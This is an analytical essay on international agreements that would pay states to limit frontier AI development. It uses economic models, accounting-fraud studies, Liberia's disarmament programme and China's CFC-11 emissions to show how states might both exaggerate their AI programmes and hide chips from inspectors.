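# Exaggerating and hiding national AI programmes: how payment for restraint and inspection work against each other

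## What would a state sell, and what would it hide?

In AI policy, payment for restraint is a bargain in which a state limits or gives up work on the most advanced AI systems in return for something such as money, chips or a promise of protection. This gives the state two reasons to misreport what it has. During negotiations, it has reason to exaggerate, because it can get more for a large and promising programme than for a small one. Once limits and inspections apply, it is better off appearing to have little. Economists and arms control researchers have studied both temptations, but seldom in connection with AI, so their work needs some adapting to apply here.

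Frontier AI development is the training of general-purpose models at or near the limit of what anyone can build. Developers run huge amounts of data through specialised chips, often for months, while software adjusts the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Few countries host companies that can do this. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) report in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that, as of January 2025, these companies were mainly in the United States and China, while companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were trying to catch up. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, estimates that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones.

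Most proposals for limiting this work limit compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems. They usually measure it by the total number of calculations in a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of the proposals, gives two reasons for limiting compute. More training compute tends to produce a more capable model, and compute is a physical resource with a concentrated supply chain, which makes it "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" (a phrase from Sastry and colleagues). The relevant chips are also rare, making up less than one in 400,000 of all chips according to an estimate given in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

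Compute is still only a rough guide to how far ahead or behind a state is in AI. The proposed ceilings that Scholefield and colleagues review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Better algorithms and data also let developers do more with the same chips, which is why Finke expects AI to keep improving even under a strict cap.

### What the payment would contain

Dennis and colleagues sort the benefits that states could share into three groups: the resources for building AI (chips, data, skilled people), access to finished AI systems, and a share of the money that AI earns. They note that a state could make any of these conditional on safety rules. Chips are the main ingredient of a frontier programme, so a buyer who pays for restraint with chips gives the seller the means to break the agreement, unless someone monitors how the seller uses them.

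*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars members from exporting nuclear material to states outside international safeguards. Under the agreement, only states that accept safeguards on AI and pass the checks could buy advanced chips in quantity. The paper concedes that this would create incentives to smuggle chips and build domestic chip industries, and that states such as Saudi Arabia might resent the division between states that may buy chips and states that may not. Members would have to develop AI carefully, but those in good standing could go on training large models.

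A draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, would require much more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitors those above 10²². Some models in use in 2025 already exceeded the upper limit. Other states would gain security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and would face sanctions if these inducements failed. The draft covers the inducements briefly and is mostly about verification. A third proposal, the *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), combines sharing AI's economic gains with preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities, chiefly with poorer countries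 in mind.

As of December 2026, no known agreement pays a state to forgo frontier AI. The nearest diplomatic step came in September, when the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The official statements, reprinted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits but include no limit and no payment. In November the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how that would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want to keep the talks narrow and exclude export controls and access to American models, which would remove two of the most likely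 forms of payment.

Governments already trade access to chips and AI models for purposes other than restraint. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let American firms sell high-end chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue, a deal that FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) criticised as pay-to-play. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described chip access as leverage in American deals with Gulf states, whose aims include protecting American technology and winning markets. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reports that China has offered AI to developing countries, with no reported condition of restraint. These cases show that chips and models can serve as payment, but they provide no evidence about how states would behave if the payment were for restraint.

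### Why the seller knows the price best

A state will sell its restraint only if joining the agreement, including any payment, leaves it at least as well off as staying out, which is its *outside option*. Suppose a state expects 10 units of benefit from pursuing its own frontier programme, and 6 from joining the agreement unpaid. The lowest price it can accept is 4. If it persuades the buyers that its own programme would bring 15, they will think the lowest price it can accept is 9. A flat benefit, identical for every member, leaves less room for this kind of exaggeration than a payment that rises with what each state gives up. But even a flat benefit has to be large enough to attract the states that matter, so those states still have an interest in overstating their outside options.

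Outsiders can observe part of a state's outside option. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, points out that heavy public debt leaves many governments little room for costly AI industrial policy. A buyer could reasonably doubt such a government if it announced a national frontier model. Other cases are harder to judge. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that middle powers could probably train frontier models within a few years by pooling computing capacity that is "existing, planned, and within-reach". That may well be right, but the planned and within-reach capacity has not been built yet, and its value depends on budgets, alliances and political will that each government knows better than outsiders do.

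The buyers can also try to make staying out less attractive, which would lower the price. MIRI's technical governance team argues that a coalition in control of advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services could restrain countries that refuse to join. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, want the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle trade, because they think China will not accept a deal that fixes it in second place. But threats do not remove the uncertainty, because how much a state fears losing foreign chips should depend on what it could build without them.

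Urpelainen (2012), in *How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation*, built a formal model of cooperation between states that have this sort of private knowledge. The paper does not discuss AI, and its examples come mostly from trade and defence. In the model, two states choose between shallow cooperation, worth 1 unit in total, and deep cooperation, worth a larger amount *B*. Deep cooperation requires changes that are hard to reverse, so each state would be in a worse position if the deal later collapsed. The change would be large for a "vulnerable" state and small for a "nonvulnerable" one. Each state knows its own type but can only estimate the other's.

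Once they have made the changes, the two states bargain over the gains. A state with outside option *Q*, facing a partner with outside option *R*, receives

*Q* + ½(*B* − *Q* − *R*).

Each state gets its outside option plus half of what remains after subtracting both states' outside options. Raising *Q* by one unit raises the state's share by half a unit, and a state whose *Q* has fallen steeply has a weak bargaining position.

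An example with invented numbers illustrates the difficulty. Suppose *B* is 2, and collapse gives a nonvulnerable state a payoff of −1 and a vulnerable state a payoff of −4. When the two types meet, the nonvulnerable state gets 2.5 and the vulnerable state gets −0.5, so the vulnerable state will refuse to sign unless its partner pays it at least 0.5. With full information, the partner pays 0.5, keeps 2, and both sign.

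If states' types are private, a nonvulnerable state can gain 0.5 by claiming to be vulnerable, whichever type its partner is. If the partner is vulnerable and says so, the two claims match, neither state owes compensation, and the liar keeps 2.5 instead of the 2 it would have had by being honest. If the partner is nonvulnerable and says so, the liar receives 0.5 in compensation and ends with 1.5 instead of 1.

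Urpelainen proves that this holds generally, whether or not the gains are small. States will not report their types honestly if honest reports lead unequal pairs into deep cooperation with compensation for the loser. To get honest reports, unequal pairs have to settle for shallow cooperation, and if a payment is still necessary, the vulnerable state pays the nonvulnerable one as a reward for reporting honestly. Urpelainen finds the 1988 free trade agreement between the United States and Canada consistent with this, since Canada had more to fear and made most of the concessions. But Canada was also much the smaller party, which is an obvious rival explanation, so this single case is weak support and the result rests mainly on the logic.

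Urpelainen shows that a forum in which states first declare their types can make deep cooperation less likely. It does so when vulnerable states would have risked deep cooperation without knowing their partner's type. When they would not have taken that risk, the forum helps, because it lets vulnerable states identify one another.

Two remedies might help. A vulnerable state could prove that it is vulnerable through an act that harms its own interests but would harm a nonvulnerable state's more, though such acts are hard to find. States could also hand the policy over to an international organisation, so that nobody can reopen the terms later. That works poorly when governments must carry out the policy at home, as they would with limits on data centres.

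The argument applies to AI with one adjustment. In Urpelainen's model, only the state knows how badly it would be placed if the deal failed after it had made its changes. In a sale of restraint, only the state knows how much it gives up by signing. The two usually go together, because a state that dismantles a real frontier programme may never recover its position, while a state with little to dismantle loses almost nothing by signing. In both settings a state can profit by falsely claiming that it is losing a great deal, and with AI the natural way to do so is to exaggerate the programme. But the model has no inspectors, and no limits that would give a state a reason to look small. Contract theory has a separate account of parties with incentives both to overstate and to understate.

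### Overstatement, concealment and their neighbours

*Overstatement* here means that a state claims more AI capacity, progress or ambition than it has, to raise the payment for restraint. *Concealment* means that it leaves existing capacity or work out of a declaration or hides it from inspectors. Overstatement can extend to a state's future AI work, so it is not the exact opposite of concealment, which applies only to what already exists.

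Strategic ambiguity and honest optimism can resemble hiding or exaggeration, but they differ from both. A government practises *strategic ambiguity* when it deliberately leaves others unsure whether it has a capability. It need not say anything false, and it usually aims to deter rivals or keep its options open. Honest optimism is harder to tell from overstatement. A ministry that budgets for 200,000 chips, places orders and ends up with 60,000 has made a poor forecast. If it had announced the same figure with no budget or supplier, hoping for a better price, it would have overstated. The public announcement could be identical in both cases, and the difference is what the government believed when it made it.

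Finally, ordinary commercial secrecy covers information such as model designs and customers' data, which companies keep from competitors whether or not a treaty exists. Withholding such information becomes concealment when the declaration has to include it. Governments may be tempted to use commercial secrecy as a pretext, but companies' concerns are often real. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets.

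How easily a state can mislead also depends on what it misreports. Plans are the easiest to inflate, since inspectors can at most look for preparations such as contracts and building sites. A buyer still can't ignore them, because plans can be carried out quickly. Finke cites a frontier data centre facility that was built in about four months. Inspectors can count present assets, chiefly chips and the buildings that house them, but a count of chips means little without their type, because new generations soon make old ones uncompetitive. The abilities of existing models are the hardest to check. Scholefield and colleagues describe model testing as an immature science in which rewording a prompt can markedly change the score. A poor result may reflect a weak model or a weak test, and a state could exploit that doubt to exaggerate its models' abilities or to hide them.

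### An example with 20,000 chips

Suppose a state owns 20,000 advanced chips, says it will own 200,000 within three years, and lists 15,000 in its *declaration*, the formal statement on which payments, limits or inspections rest. Inspectors visit the listed sites and find 15,000 chips of the stated type. They can now confirm the declaration's *correctness*, which in nuclear safeguards means that what the state declared exists and is as described. If the state had listed 25,000 chips, the same visit would have exposed the inflated figure.

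A finding of *completeness* would mean that the state had left nothing out. Here it would be false, because the list omits 5,000 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible rate for a 2023 data-centre chip, 5,000 of them would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft in about six days.

Neither finding concerns the 200,000 planned chips, which the state did not declare as property and which do not exist. They can still affect the payment through the *baseline*, the level of activity from which the parties measure a reduction. If the agreement allows 10,000 chips and pays $1,000 for each chip given up, the payment is $190 million with the state's plan as the baseline, $10 million with its true holdings, and $5 million with its declared holdings. In each case, the state can give up 5,000 of its listed chips, pass a recount of the remainder,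 and still own 15,000.

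## Can a state exaggerate and hide at the same time?

Nobody would believe a state that gave two different totals for the same chips in the same document. The two figures in the last example were compatible because the 200,000 chips were a plan and the 15,000 were an inventory. If the state never expected to reach 200,000, it was exaggerating and hiding at once without contradicting itself.

A state can also exaggerate one part of its programme and hide another, exaggerate and hide at different times, or do each for a different audience. These methods can overlap, but each leaves a different kind of evidence.

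### Four ways to combine the lies

Exaggerated plans and an understated present stock are the easiest pair of claims to reconcile, since any growing programme owns less than it intends to own. If a plan has no contracts or budget behind it, the buyer can infer that it is probably inflated, but not that 5,000 chips were left off the list. The state might expose those chips itself when it tries to show that it could use 200,000, for example by presenting its engineers and the models they have trained. If one of those models needed more computation than the 15,000 listed chips could have supplied, the buyer would learn that the list was incomplete.

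When a state exaggerates one part of its programme and hides another, the two lies can offset each other in a total that covers both, such as national chip imports. Suppose a state imports 20,000 chips, puts 15,000 in a civilian data centre and 5,000 at a military site, and declares that all 20,000 are in the data centre. The declaration would match the import records. Only a count at the data centre would reveal a problem, and inspectors who found 5,000 chips missing would still not know whether the state had hidden, resold or lost them.

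A state can also exaggerate while negotiating the price and hide once limits apply. It might claim 30,000 chips during the talks and declare 15,000 two years later. Anyone who kept the first figure can ask what happened to the other half. The state could admit that it had exaggerated, which might cost it part of the payment, or say that it had sold or scrapped the chips, which should have left records. If it really owns 20,000, both figures are false, but comparing them shows only that something is wrong. Early exaggeration can even make a later, honest declaration look like concealment. Innocence is hard to prove without records, as Iraq found after secretly destroying weapons in 1991.

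A state contradicts itself most plainly when it tells the payer that its programme is large and tells the inspectors that it is small. The payer and the inspectors could discover this by comparing what they were told. They may not do so, because they can belong to separate bodies, and rules that protect companies' secrets may stop inspectors from sharing what they have seen. One remedy, discussed later, is to require a single declaration for all purposes, though that declaration could still be false.

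### One statement, two audiences

In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989), the economists Farrell and Gibbons worked out when a second listener makes a speaker more honest. Cheap talk is their term for claims that cost nothing to make, bind nobody and cannot be verified. One of their examples is a firm that wants a high credit rating from bond raters and low wage demands from its union. If it spoke only to the raters, it would always claim to be doing well, and if it spoke only to the union, it would always claim to be doing badly, so neither would have reason to believe it. If it has to address both together, a lie that helps it with one audience hurts it with the other, so it may do best by telling the truth.

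In their model, the speaker knows which of two situations is the true one, and each listener wants to act on the truth. Let *v*₁ be what the speaker gains in situation 1 if the first listener believes the truth instead of the falsehood, and let *w*₁ be the same gain from the second listener. The corresponding gains in situation 2 are *v*₂ and *w*₂. A negative number means that the speaker would prefer that listener to be wrong. The speaker can be credible in private with the first listener only if neither *v*₁ nor *v*₂ is negative, and with the second only if neither *w*₁ nor *w*₂ is. In public, only the sums matter:

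*v*₁ + *w*₁ ≥ 0 and *v*₂ + *w*₂ ≥ 0.

A speaker who would be honest with each listener in private would therefore also be honest in public. The reverse is not always true, because two sums can be positive even when some of the numbers in them are negative.

Some invented numbers show what this could mean for a sale of restraint. A state has a large or a small AI programme and makes a claim about its size to a payer and an inspectorate. If the payer believes the programme is large, the state gains 10. If the inspectorate believes it is large, the state must hand over a large number of chips. The state loses 6 by doing so if its programme is large, but 14 if it is small, because it would first have to buy the chips. In public, where both listeners hear the same claim, a state with a large programme gains 4 by telling the truth, and a state with a small one would lose 4 by exaggerating. Both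 are therefore honest, although neither would have been credible to either listener in private. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

Now suppose that a state believed to be large faces intrusive inspections instead of a demand for chips. A large state has more secrets to lose, so inspections cost it 14 and a small state only 6. The large state gains 4 by claiming to be small, and the small state gains 4 by claiming to be large. Because each wants to pass for the other, neither audience can learn anything from their claims. With equal payments, publicity makes states honest only if being thought large costs a small state more than it costs a large one. This is likely to be true of a demand for chips, but inspections could easily cost the large state more.

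A second audience can also make a state lie when it would have told the truth in private. Suppose a state of either size saves 3 by giving inspectors accurate information, because this prevents false alarms. It would tell them the truth in confidence. If the payer were listening, a small state would have to give up 10 to save 3, so it would lie. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, and they suggest treaty negotiations as an example, because fully public talks might contain nothing except "vacuous posturing". If accuracy were worth 12 instead of 3, the small state would tell the truth even in front of the payer, who would then benefit from the inspectors' presence.

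Sometimes a speaker does best by saying nothing. Farrell and Gibbons imagine a manager with one promotion to offer and two candidates, each of whom will stay with the firm as long as the chances seem about even. Any honest statement would drive one of them away, so the manager keeps quiet and retains both. A state could do the same if a payer unsure of its programme's size would treat it as large, while an inspectorate unsure of the size would treat it as small. In the example where both states are honest, silence would then be worth 10 to each, whereas speaking would be worth 4 to the large state and nothing to the small one. This gives a state a financial motive for strategic ambiguity, even when everyone would have believed a public statement.

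These results come from a very simple model with two types of speaker. In a master's thesis, *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, McLean (2008) allowed for three types and found cases in which a speaker could inform the listeners in private but no public statement was credible. Laboratory experiments give some support to the general idea. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov had people play such games and found that adding a listener changed what speakers communicated. Speakers also conveyed more information in the games where honest communication was possible in theory.

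The model fits speeches, national strategies and claims made during negotiations. It does not fit a declaration that directly determines a payment or a limit, because it assumes that statements have no direct consequences for the speaker. Farrell and Gibbons make the same distinction for company accounts, since a firm's tax bill depends on the profits it reports.

### What a consistent lie costs

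A company that invents profits to impress investors can either leave them out of its tax return, which creates a discrepancy with what it told investors, or pay tax on money it never earned. In 2004, the accounting researchers Merle Erickson, Michelle Hanlon and Edward Maydew measured how much firms had paid to keep their tax returns consistent with their reports to investors.

Chicago Booth's *How Much Are Nonexistent Earnings Worth?* describes a study of firms that paid tax on earnings they had invented. The researchers began with 140 firms that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had accused of accounting fraud, and kept 27 that had restated their accounts in connection with accusations made between 1996 and 2002. They estimated the tax on the invented earnings by comparing the original accounts with the corrected ones. Together the 27 firms had overstated their earnings by about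 $3.36 billion and paid $320 million in tax on them. The average across firms was 11 cents of tax per invented dollar. One of them, Material Sciences, overstated its 1996 income by $5.6 million and paid nearly $2.2 million in extra tax.

Only 15 of the 27 firms in the average paid tax on the overstatement, at about 20 cents per dollar, according to the University of Michigan's *Firms are willing to pay taxes on fraudulent earnings to avoid suspicion*. The other 12 paid no current tax on it. Six of these deferred some of the tax, and six had nothing to pay because they were making losses for tax purposes.

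The firms that paid tax on invented profits probably did so to avoid awkward questions. A firm that reports a profit to investors but pays no tax on it has to explain the difference in its accounts, where an analyst may notice it. If the firm pays, it has nothing to explain, and the tax authority has no reason to investigate a firm that is paying too much. The researchers therefore doubted that proposals in Congress to bring accounting and tax rules closer together would stop firms from inventing profits.

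That conclusion is limited because the sample contains only firms that the regulator accused, so it cannot show how many others stayed honest because they did not want to pay the tax. Comparing the two reports can also be useful when a firm has not paid the extra tax to make them consistent. Lev and Nissim (2004) cite press reports that Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, had reported billions of dollars in earnings while paying negligible income tax.

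A state that gave payers and inspectors the same inflated figure would face costs, such as higher membership fees or more inspections. If the state were paid $1,000 for each chip it gave up, and each invented chip cost it $200, it would still make $800 per invented chip. Requiring consistent figures would therefore deter exaggeration only if reporting an extra chip cost the state nearly as much as it was paid for giving one up. Inspectors have one advantage over the tax authority in this case, because they can count chips.

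Liars may also spend money to make the lie look real. One firm in the fraud study shipped empty boxes to an invented customer at an employee's address. *The Economics of Fraudulent Accounting* (Kedia and Philippon, 2005) models bad managers who hire and invest too much so that investors cannot distinguish them from good ones. A state that wanted to pass for a major AI power might similarly build data centres and recruit engineers it did not otherwise want. Its exaggeration would then become partly true, and an offer to pay for restraint would have increased the world's AI capacity.

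### Liberia: too many fighters, too few guns

In December 2003, after 14 years of civil war in Liberia, the United Nations began paying fighters from the country's three main factions to disarm. Each was to receive $300, along with food, counselling and education. *Disarmament Kicks Off On A Chaotic Note* (Dukuly, 2003) reported that the programme was meant for 40,000 combatants, which was also the number that the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, estimated at the time.

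More than 9,000 people soon arrived at the first camp, which had room for 1,000, according to Agenzia Fides' *Pause in UN Disarmament Programme*. There was not enough money for them all, shooting broke out, and the UN suspended the programme. By October 2004, about 100,000 young people needed help returning to civilian life, according to UN News' *Liberia* (2004). The Peace Accords Matrix's *Demobilization* puts the number of fighters to be demobilised at 103,000 to 107,000.

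The number of weapons handed in rose more slowly than the number of fighters who registered. AFP's *Thousands of ex-fighters register, disarm in Liberia* (2003) gave totals for the first ten days, and UN News' *UN mission disarms over 18,000 ex-rebels in Liberia* (2004) gave them from the start to late April. The UN relaunched the programme between those dates, and in the first week after the relaunch fewer than half of those who registered handed in a gun. Mail & Guardian's *Where are Liberia's weapons going?* (2004) reported fears that fighters were hiding the remaining weapons or had taken them across the border.

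| Period | People | Weapons | Weapons per 100 people | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ten days, December 2003 | over 12,600 | over 9,000 | about 71 | AFP |
| First week after relaunch, 15 to 20 April 2004 | 1,789 | 782 | 44 | Mail & Guardian |
| Whole period to 28 April 2004 | over 18,415 | 10,653 | about 58 | UN News |

Neither gap proves that anyone lied. The original estimate of 40,000 may have been too low. The faction sizes that the Peace Accords Matrix quotes add up to 77,000, which would reduce the excess from more than 60,000 people to between 26,000 and 30,000. Armed groups also include people who do not carry a gun of their own. Still, there were reports of both kinds of deception at the time. StrategyPage's *Liberia* (2004), an unsourced military commentary, mentions people who found a weapon and claimed to be fighters, and says that many of those who disarmed were thought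 to have kept another gun. Both distortions probably occurred, but the figures are not enough to establish how large either was.

The payment rules would explain the pattern. The UN paid per person, so people could make money by claiming to be fighters, while someone who already qualified gained nothing by handing in a second gun. The two deceptions could also support each other, since a gun that one fighter held back could serve as another person's proof of having fought. An AI agreement that paid a fixed sum for each laboratory closed would similarly give states reason to declare as many laboratories as possible and give up few chips with each.

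Unlike a bargain between states, Liberia involved thousands of people making their own decisions, and nobody had to plan how to combine the two lies. The same can happen inside a state that has signed an agreement, if private companies have their own reasons to break it.

### China's CFC plants

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are chemicals once common in refrigerators and insulating foam. They damage the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 set out to eliminate them. Under later amendments, rich countries pay for much of the phase-out in developing countries through the Multilateral Fund.

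China bargained partly on what it might do in future. Zhao and Ortolano, in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, attribute its strong position to its ability to expand rapidly and its status as the developing world's largest producer and consumer of ozone-depleting substances. China declined to join until the treaty guaranteed financial and technical help. Its potential for growth was real, and by 1997 it accounted for 34 per cent of world production of these substances. There is no known evidence that it overstated its CFC capacity to raise the price.

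In 1999 the Fund agreed to pay China $150 million over ten years to close all its CFC production, and reached a similar agreement with India for $82 million, according to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee to the Eleventh Meeting of the Parties* (1999). The World Bank (2013), which helped carry out the work, said China had closed its capacity to make CFCs and halons, a related group of chemicals, nearly three years early.

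The clearest case of inflation in this industry comes from another scheme, the Clean Development Mechanism, a system of carbon credits. Companies earned credits for burning HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that chemical plants produce as a by-product. Yang (2024), in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*, notes that this led producers to make the gas deliberately in order to be paid to destroy it. They did not need to lie about quantities, because they had raised the baseline by actually producing more. UN News' *UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030* reported that, under a later agreement with China on HCFCs, the chemicals that replaced CFCs, the Fund would pay up to $385 million, partly to retire unused capacity. Paying for unused capacity could reward a country for keeping idle factories on its books.

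Atmospheric measurements provided evidence of concealment. In 2018 scientists reported in *Nature* that the concentration of CFC-11, one of the main CFCs, had been falling about half as fast since 2013 as in the previous decade. They estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Later research traced more than half of the increase to China. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, bought samples from Chinese suppliers and found CFC-11 in the ingredients for insulating foam. The agency estimated China's emissions at between 10,000 and 12,000 tonnes a year.

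As Yang describes, the Chinese government at first rejected the group's accusations as baseless. Four months later it admitted that its monitoring system was extremely weak. The government reported in UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019) that officials inspected 1,172 companies in the autumn of 2018 and fined six for using CFC-11. They also destroyed three hidden factories in 2018 and 2019. Unexpected emissions then fell sharply.

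Most of this evidence points to private firms. Stricter building standards and the phase-out of an HCFC had made legal foaming agents more expensive, so foam makers could save money by going back to CFC-11. Yang explains that the state kept about 50 licensed chemical producers under quotas and frequent inspection, but paid much less attention to the many small companies that made foam. Officials did not expect anyone to return to a banned chemical, and they lacked the equipment to detect it. The trade damaged the government's reputation, and the government had little obvious reason to organise it. The CFC phase-out seems to have worked for CFC-12, the other main CFC. In *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat the fall in those emissions as evidence of success.

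The scale of the production is uncertain. Yang takes the small size of the three factories as a sign that there was no widespread return to making CFCs. But officials reported finding only about 43 tonnes of CFC-11 and 250 tonnes of its main raw material there, while emissions exceeded 10,000 tonnes a year. Seized stock doesn't measure annual output, but other factories probably escaped detection. It is unclear whether local officials knew about them.

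Checks based on reported figures were little help. In May 2019, the month officials destroyed the third factory, a Chinese industry association argued that significant use of CFC-11 was impossible because sales of legal foaming agents matched the country's foam output. *Efforts to clamp out ozone-depleting substances* (Hou, 2019) quotes the association's statement. The scientists who measured the air did not have to rely on declarations.

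The payments also gave the Fund much less leverage by the time the new emissions began. The last of the $150 million was due in about 2009, some four years earlier, so the Fund had no instalment left to withhold for CFCs. But China was still receiving money for HCFCs, and in 2018 Japan warned that support for the Fund might be hard to maintain if production was continuing in countries it was helping. A government in that position has good reason to crack down once outsiders have evidence, but some reason to avoid investigating closely before then. The same would be true of a government paid to keep its AI companies below a training limit.

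## When do the two temptations cancel out?

A declaration that fixes both a payment and a limit is no longer cheap talk. Suppose an agreement counts capacity in thousands of chips. It pays a state 2 for each unit that the state declares, and the state must surrender every declared unit above a limit of 50, which costs it 3 per unit. Nobody inspects anything. A state that declares *r* units ends up with

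2*r* if *r* is 50 or less, and 2*r* − 3(*r* − 50) if *r* is more than 50.

This amount rises to 100 at *r* = 50 and then falls by 1 with each further unit, so every state declares 50, whatever it owns. Only a state that owns exactly 50 has no reason to lie. A state with 20 units gains 60 by exaggerating, since it would have received only 40 by declaring honestly. A state with 100 units gains 50 by hiding half of them, since by declaring honestly it would have received 200 but surrendered chips worth 150.

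With one small and one large state, the payer spends 200 and removes nothing. Honest reports would have cost it 240 and removed 50 units. A different limit does not solve the problem. If the limit were 20, both states would declare 20, and the payer would waste 80 instead of 200. Raising the payment to 4 per unit would lead the large state to declare its hidden chips, because it would receive more for each chip than the chip was worth to it. But any state that could buy chips for 3 could then profit by handing them over.

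Economists use the term *countervailing incentives* when some parties gain by overstating a private fact and others by understating it. In this case the two temptations do limit each other, since neither state goes past 50. But both states report that same false number, so the payer cannot tell which state is which, an outcome called *pooling*.

### Where the incentive changes direction

In most models of private information, everyone wants to lie in the same direction. A builder, for example, wants the client to think its costs are higher than they are. Because the client cannot see the true costs, it has to pay a low-cost builder more than that builder needs, and economists call the excess an *information rent*. The client can reduce the rent by ordering less from builders who report high costs, since a low-cost builder then gains less by imitating them. Aguirre and Beitia (2014), in *Countervailing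 Incentives in Adverse Selection Models*, describe the standard result as the payer accepting a less efficient deal to pay less rent.

*Countervailing incentives in agency problems* (Lewis and Sappington, 1989) studies a regulated firm for which the same lie both helps and hurts. The firm has a cost for each unit it produces and a fixed cost. The regulator sees neither, but knows that firms with higher unit costs have lower fixed costs. An old power station, cheap to own but expensive to run, would be an example.

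Suppose the firm produces *q* units and exaggerates its unit cost by a small amount *d*. The regulator pays it an extra *d* on each unit, but also infers that its fixed cost is lower and reimburses less for that. If the fixed cost falls by *k* for each increase of 1 in the unit cost, the firm's gain from the lie is roughly

*d* × (*q* − *k*).

A firm wants to exaggerate its unit cost when *q* is larger than *k*, and to understate it when *q* is smaller. Firms with low unit costs therefore exaggerate, because they produce a lot, while firms with high unit costs produce less and understate. A firm in between, for which *q* equals *k*, gains nothing from a small lie in either direction. In the best contract the regulator can offer, this is the only firm that earns no rent.

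Aguirre and Beitia turned this into a general test. The first step is to work out the deal that the payer would offer if it knew everything. Let *u*(*l*, *θ*) be the agent's welfare, leaving out the payment, when it takes action *l* and its private number is *θ*, and let *l*\*(*θ*) be the action in the full-information deal. Countervailing incentives arise exactly when some *θ̂* inside the range satisfies

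∂*u*(*l*\*(*θ̂*), *θ̂*)/∂*θ* = 0.

There has to be a type in the middle whose welfare would not change if its private number were slightly different. Agents on one side of that type overstate their number, and those on the other side understate it. The proof assumes that the derivative only rises or only falls as *θ* increases. Aguirre and Beitia call the theorem almost tautological, but it lets a payer look for the problem before designing the contract.

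If the derivative is zero for every type, the temptations cancel completely, and the payer can get the full-information deal without paying any rent. An agreement that took away every declared chip and paid its owner exactly what the chip was worth to them would have this property. No state could gain by lying about its total or by joining, so the payer would be relying on indifferent states to take part.

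### A range in which nobody lies

Complete cancellation is easier to achieve with only two kinds of party. Laffont and Martimort's textbook *The Theory of Incentives I* (2001) analyses a buyer facing a firm that has either low or high costs and could earn money elsewhere if its costs are low. Invented numbers illustrate the result.

Suppose a unit costs the firm either 2 or 4 to make, with equal probability. The buyer values the first unit at about 10 and each further unit at about 1 less than the one before. If the buyer knew the firm's cost, it would buy 8 units from a low-cost firm and 6 from a high-cost one. It would pay either firm its costs plus whatever that firm could earn elsewhere, which is nothing for the high-cost firm.

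If the low-cost firm, like the high-cost firm, could earn nothing elsewhere, the buyer would pay it 16 for 8 units, which would only cover its costs. It would lie, because by claiming to have high costs it would receive 24 for 6 units that cost it 12, a profit of 12. If it could earn 14 elsewhere, the buyer would have to pay it 30 for the 8 units. It would then make 14 by telling the truth and 12 by lying. A high-cost firm that claimed to have low costs would receive 30 for units that cost it 32, so neither firm would lie. But if the low-cost firm could earn 18 elsewhere, the buyer would have to pay it 34, and the high-cost firm could make 2 by claiming to have low costs.

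The buyer's best contract depends on how good the low-cost firm's alternative is:

| Low-cost firm's earnings elsewhere | Who would lie about the full-information deal | Units bought from low-cost firm | Units bought from high-cost firm | Who earns a rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 8 | Low-cost firm | 8 | 4 | Low-cost firm |
| 8 to 12 | Low-cost firm | 8 | 4 to 6 | Nobody |
| 12 to 16 | Nobody | 8 | 6 | Nobody |
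| 16 to 20 | High-cost firm | 8 to 10 | 6 | Nobody |
| Above 20 | High-cost firm | 10 | 6 | High-cost firm |

When the low-cost firm has a poor alternative, the buyer orders too little from the high-cost firm so that the low-cost firm is less tempted to pose as a high-cost one. When the alternative is very good, the buyer orders too much from the low-cost firm, because a high-cost firm posing as a low-cost one would find the extra units expensive to make. When the alternative is worth between 12 and 16, the buyer does not need to do either.

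The limits of that range are the quantities the two firms would sell, 6 and 8, each multiplied by the cost difference of 2. If other firms had costs between 2 and 4, firms with neighbouring costs would sell more similar quantities and the range would be narrower. With a continuous spread of costs, the value of the alternative would have to fall by exactly the right amount at every cost level. A payer trying to buy restraint from many states could hardly count on that, especially since it would have to know their outside options to check.

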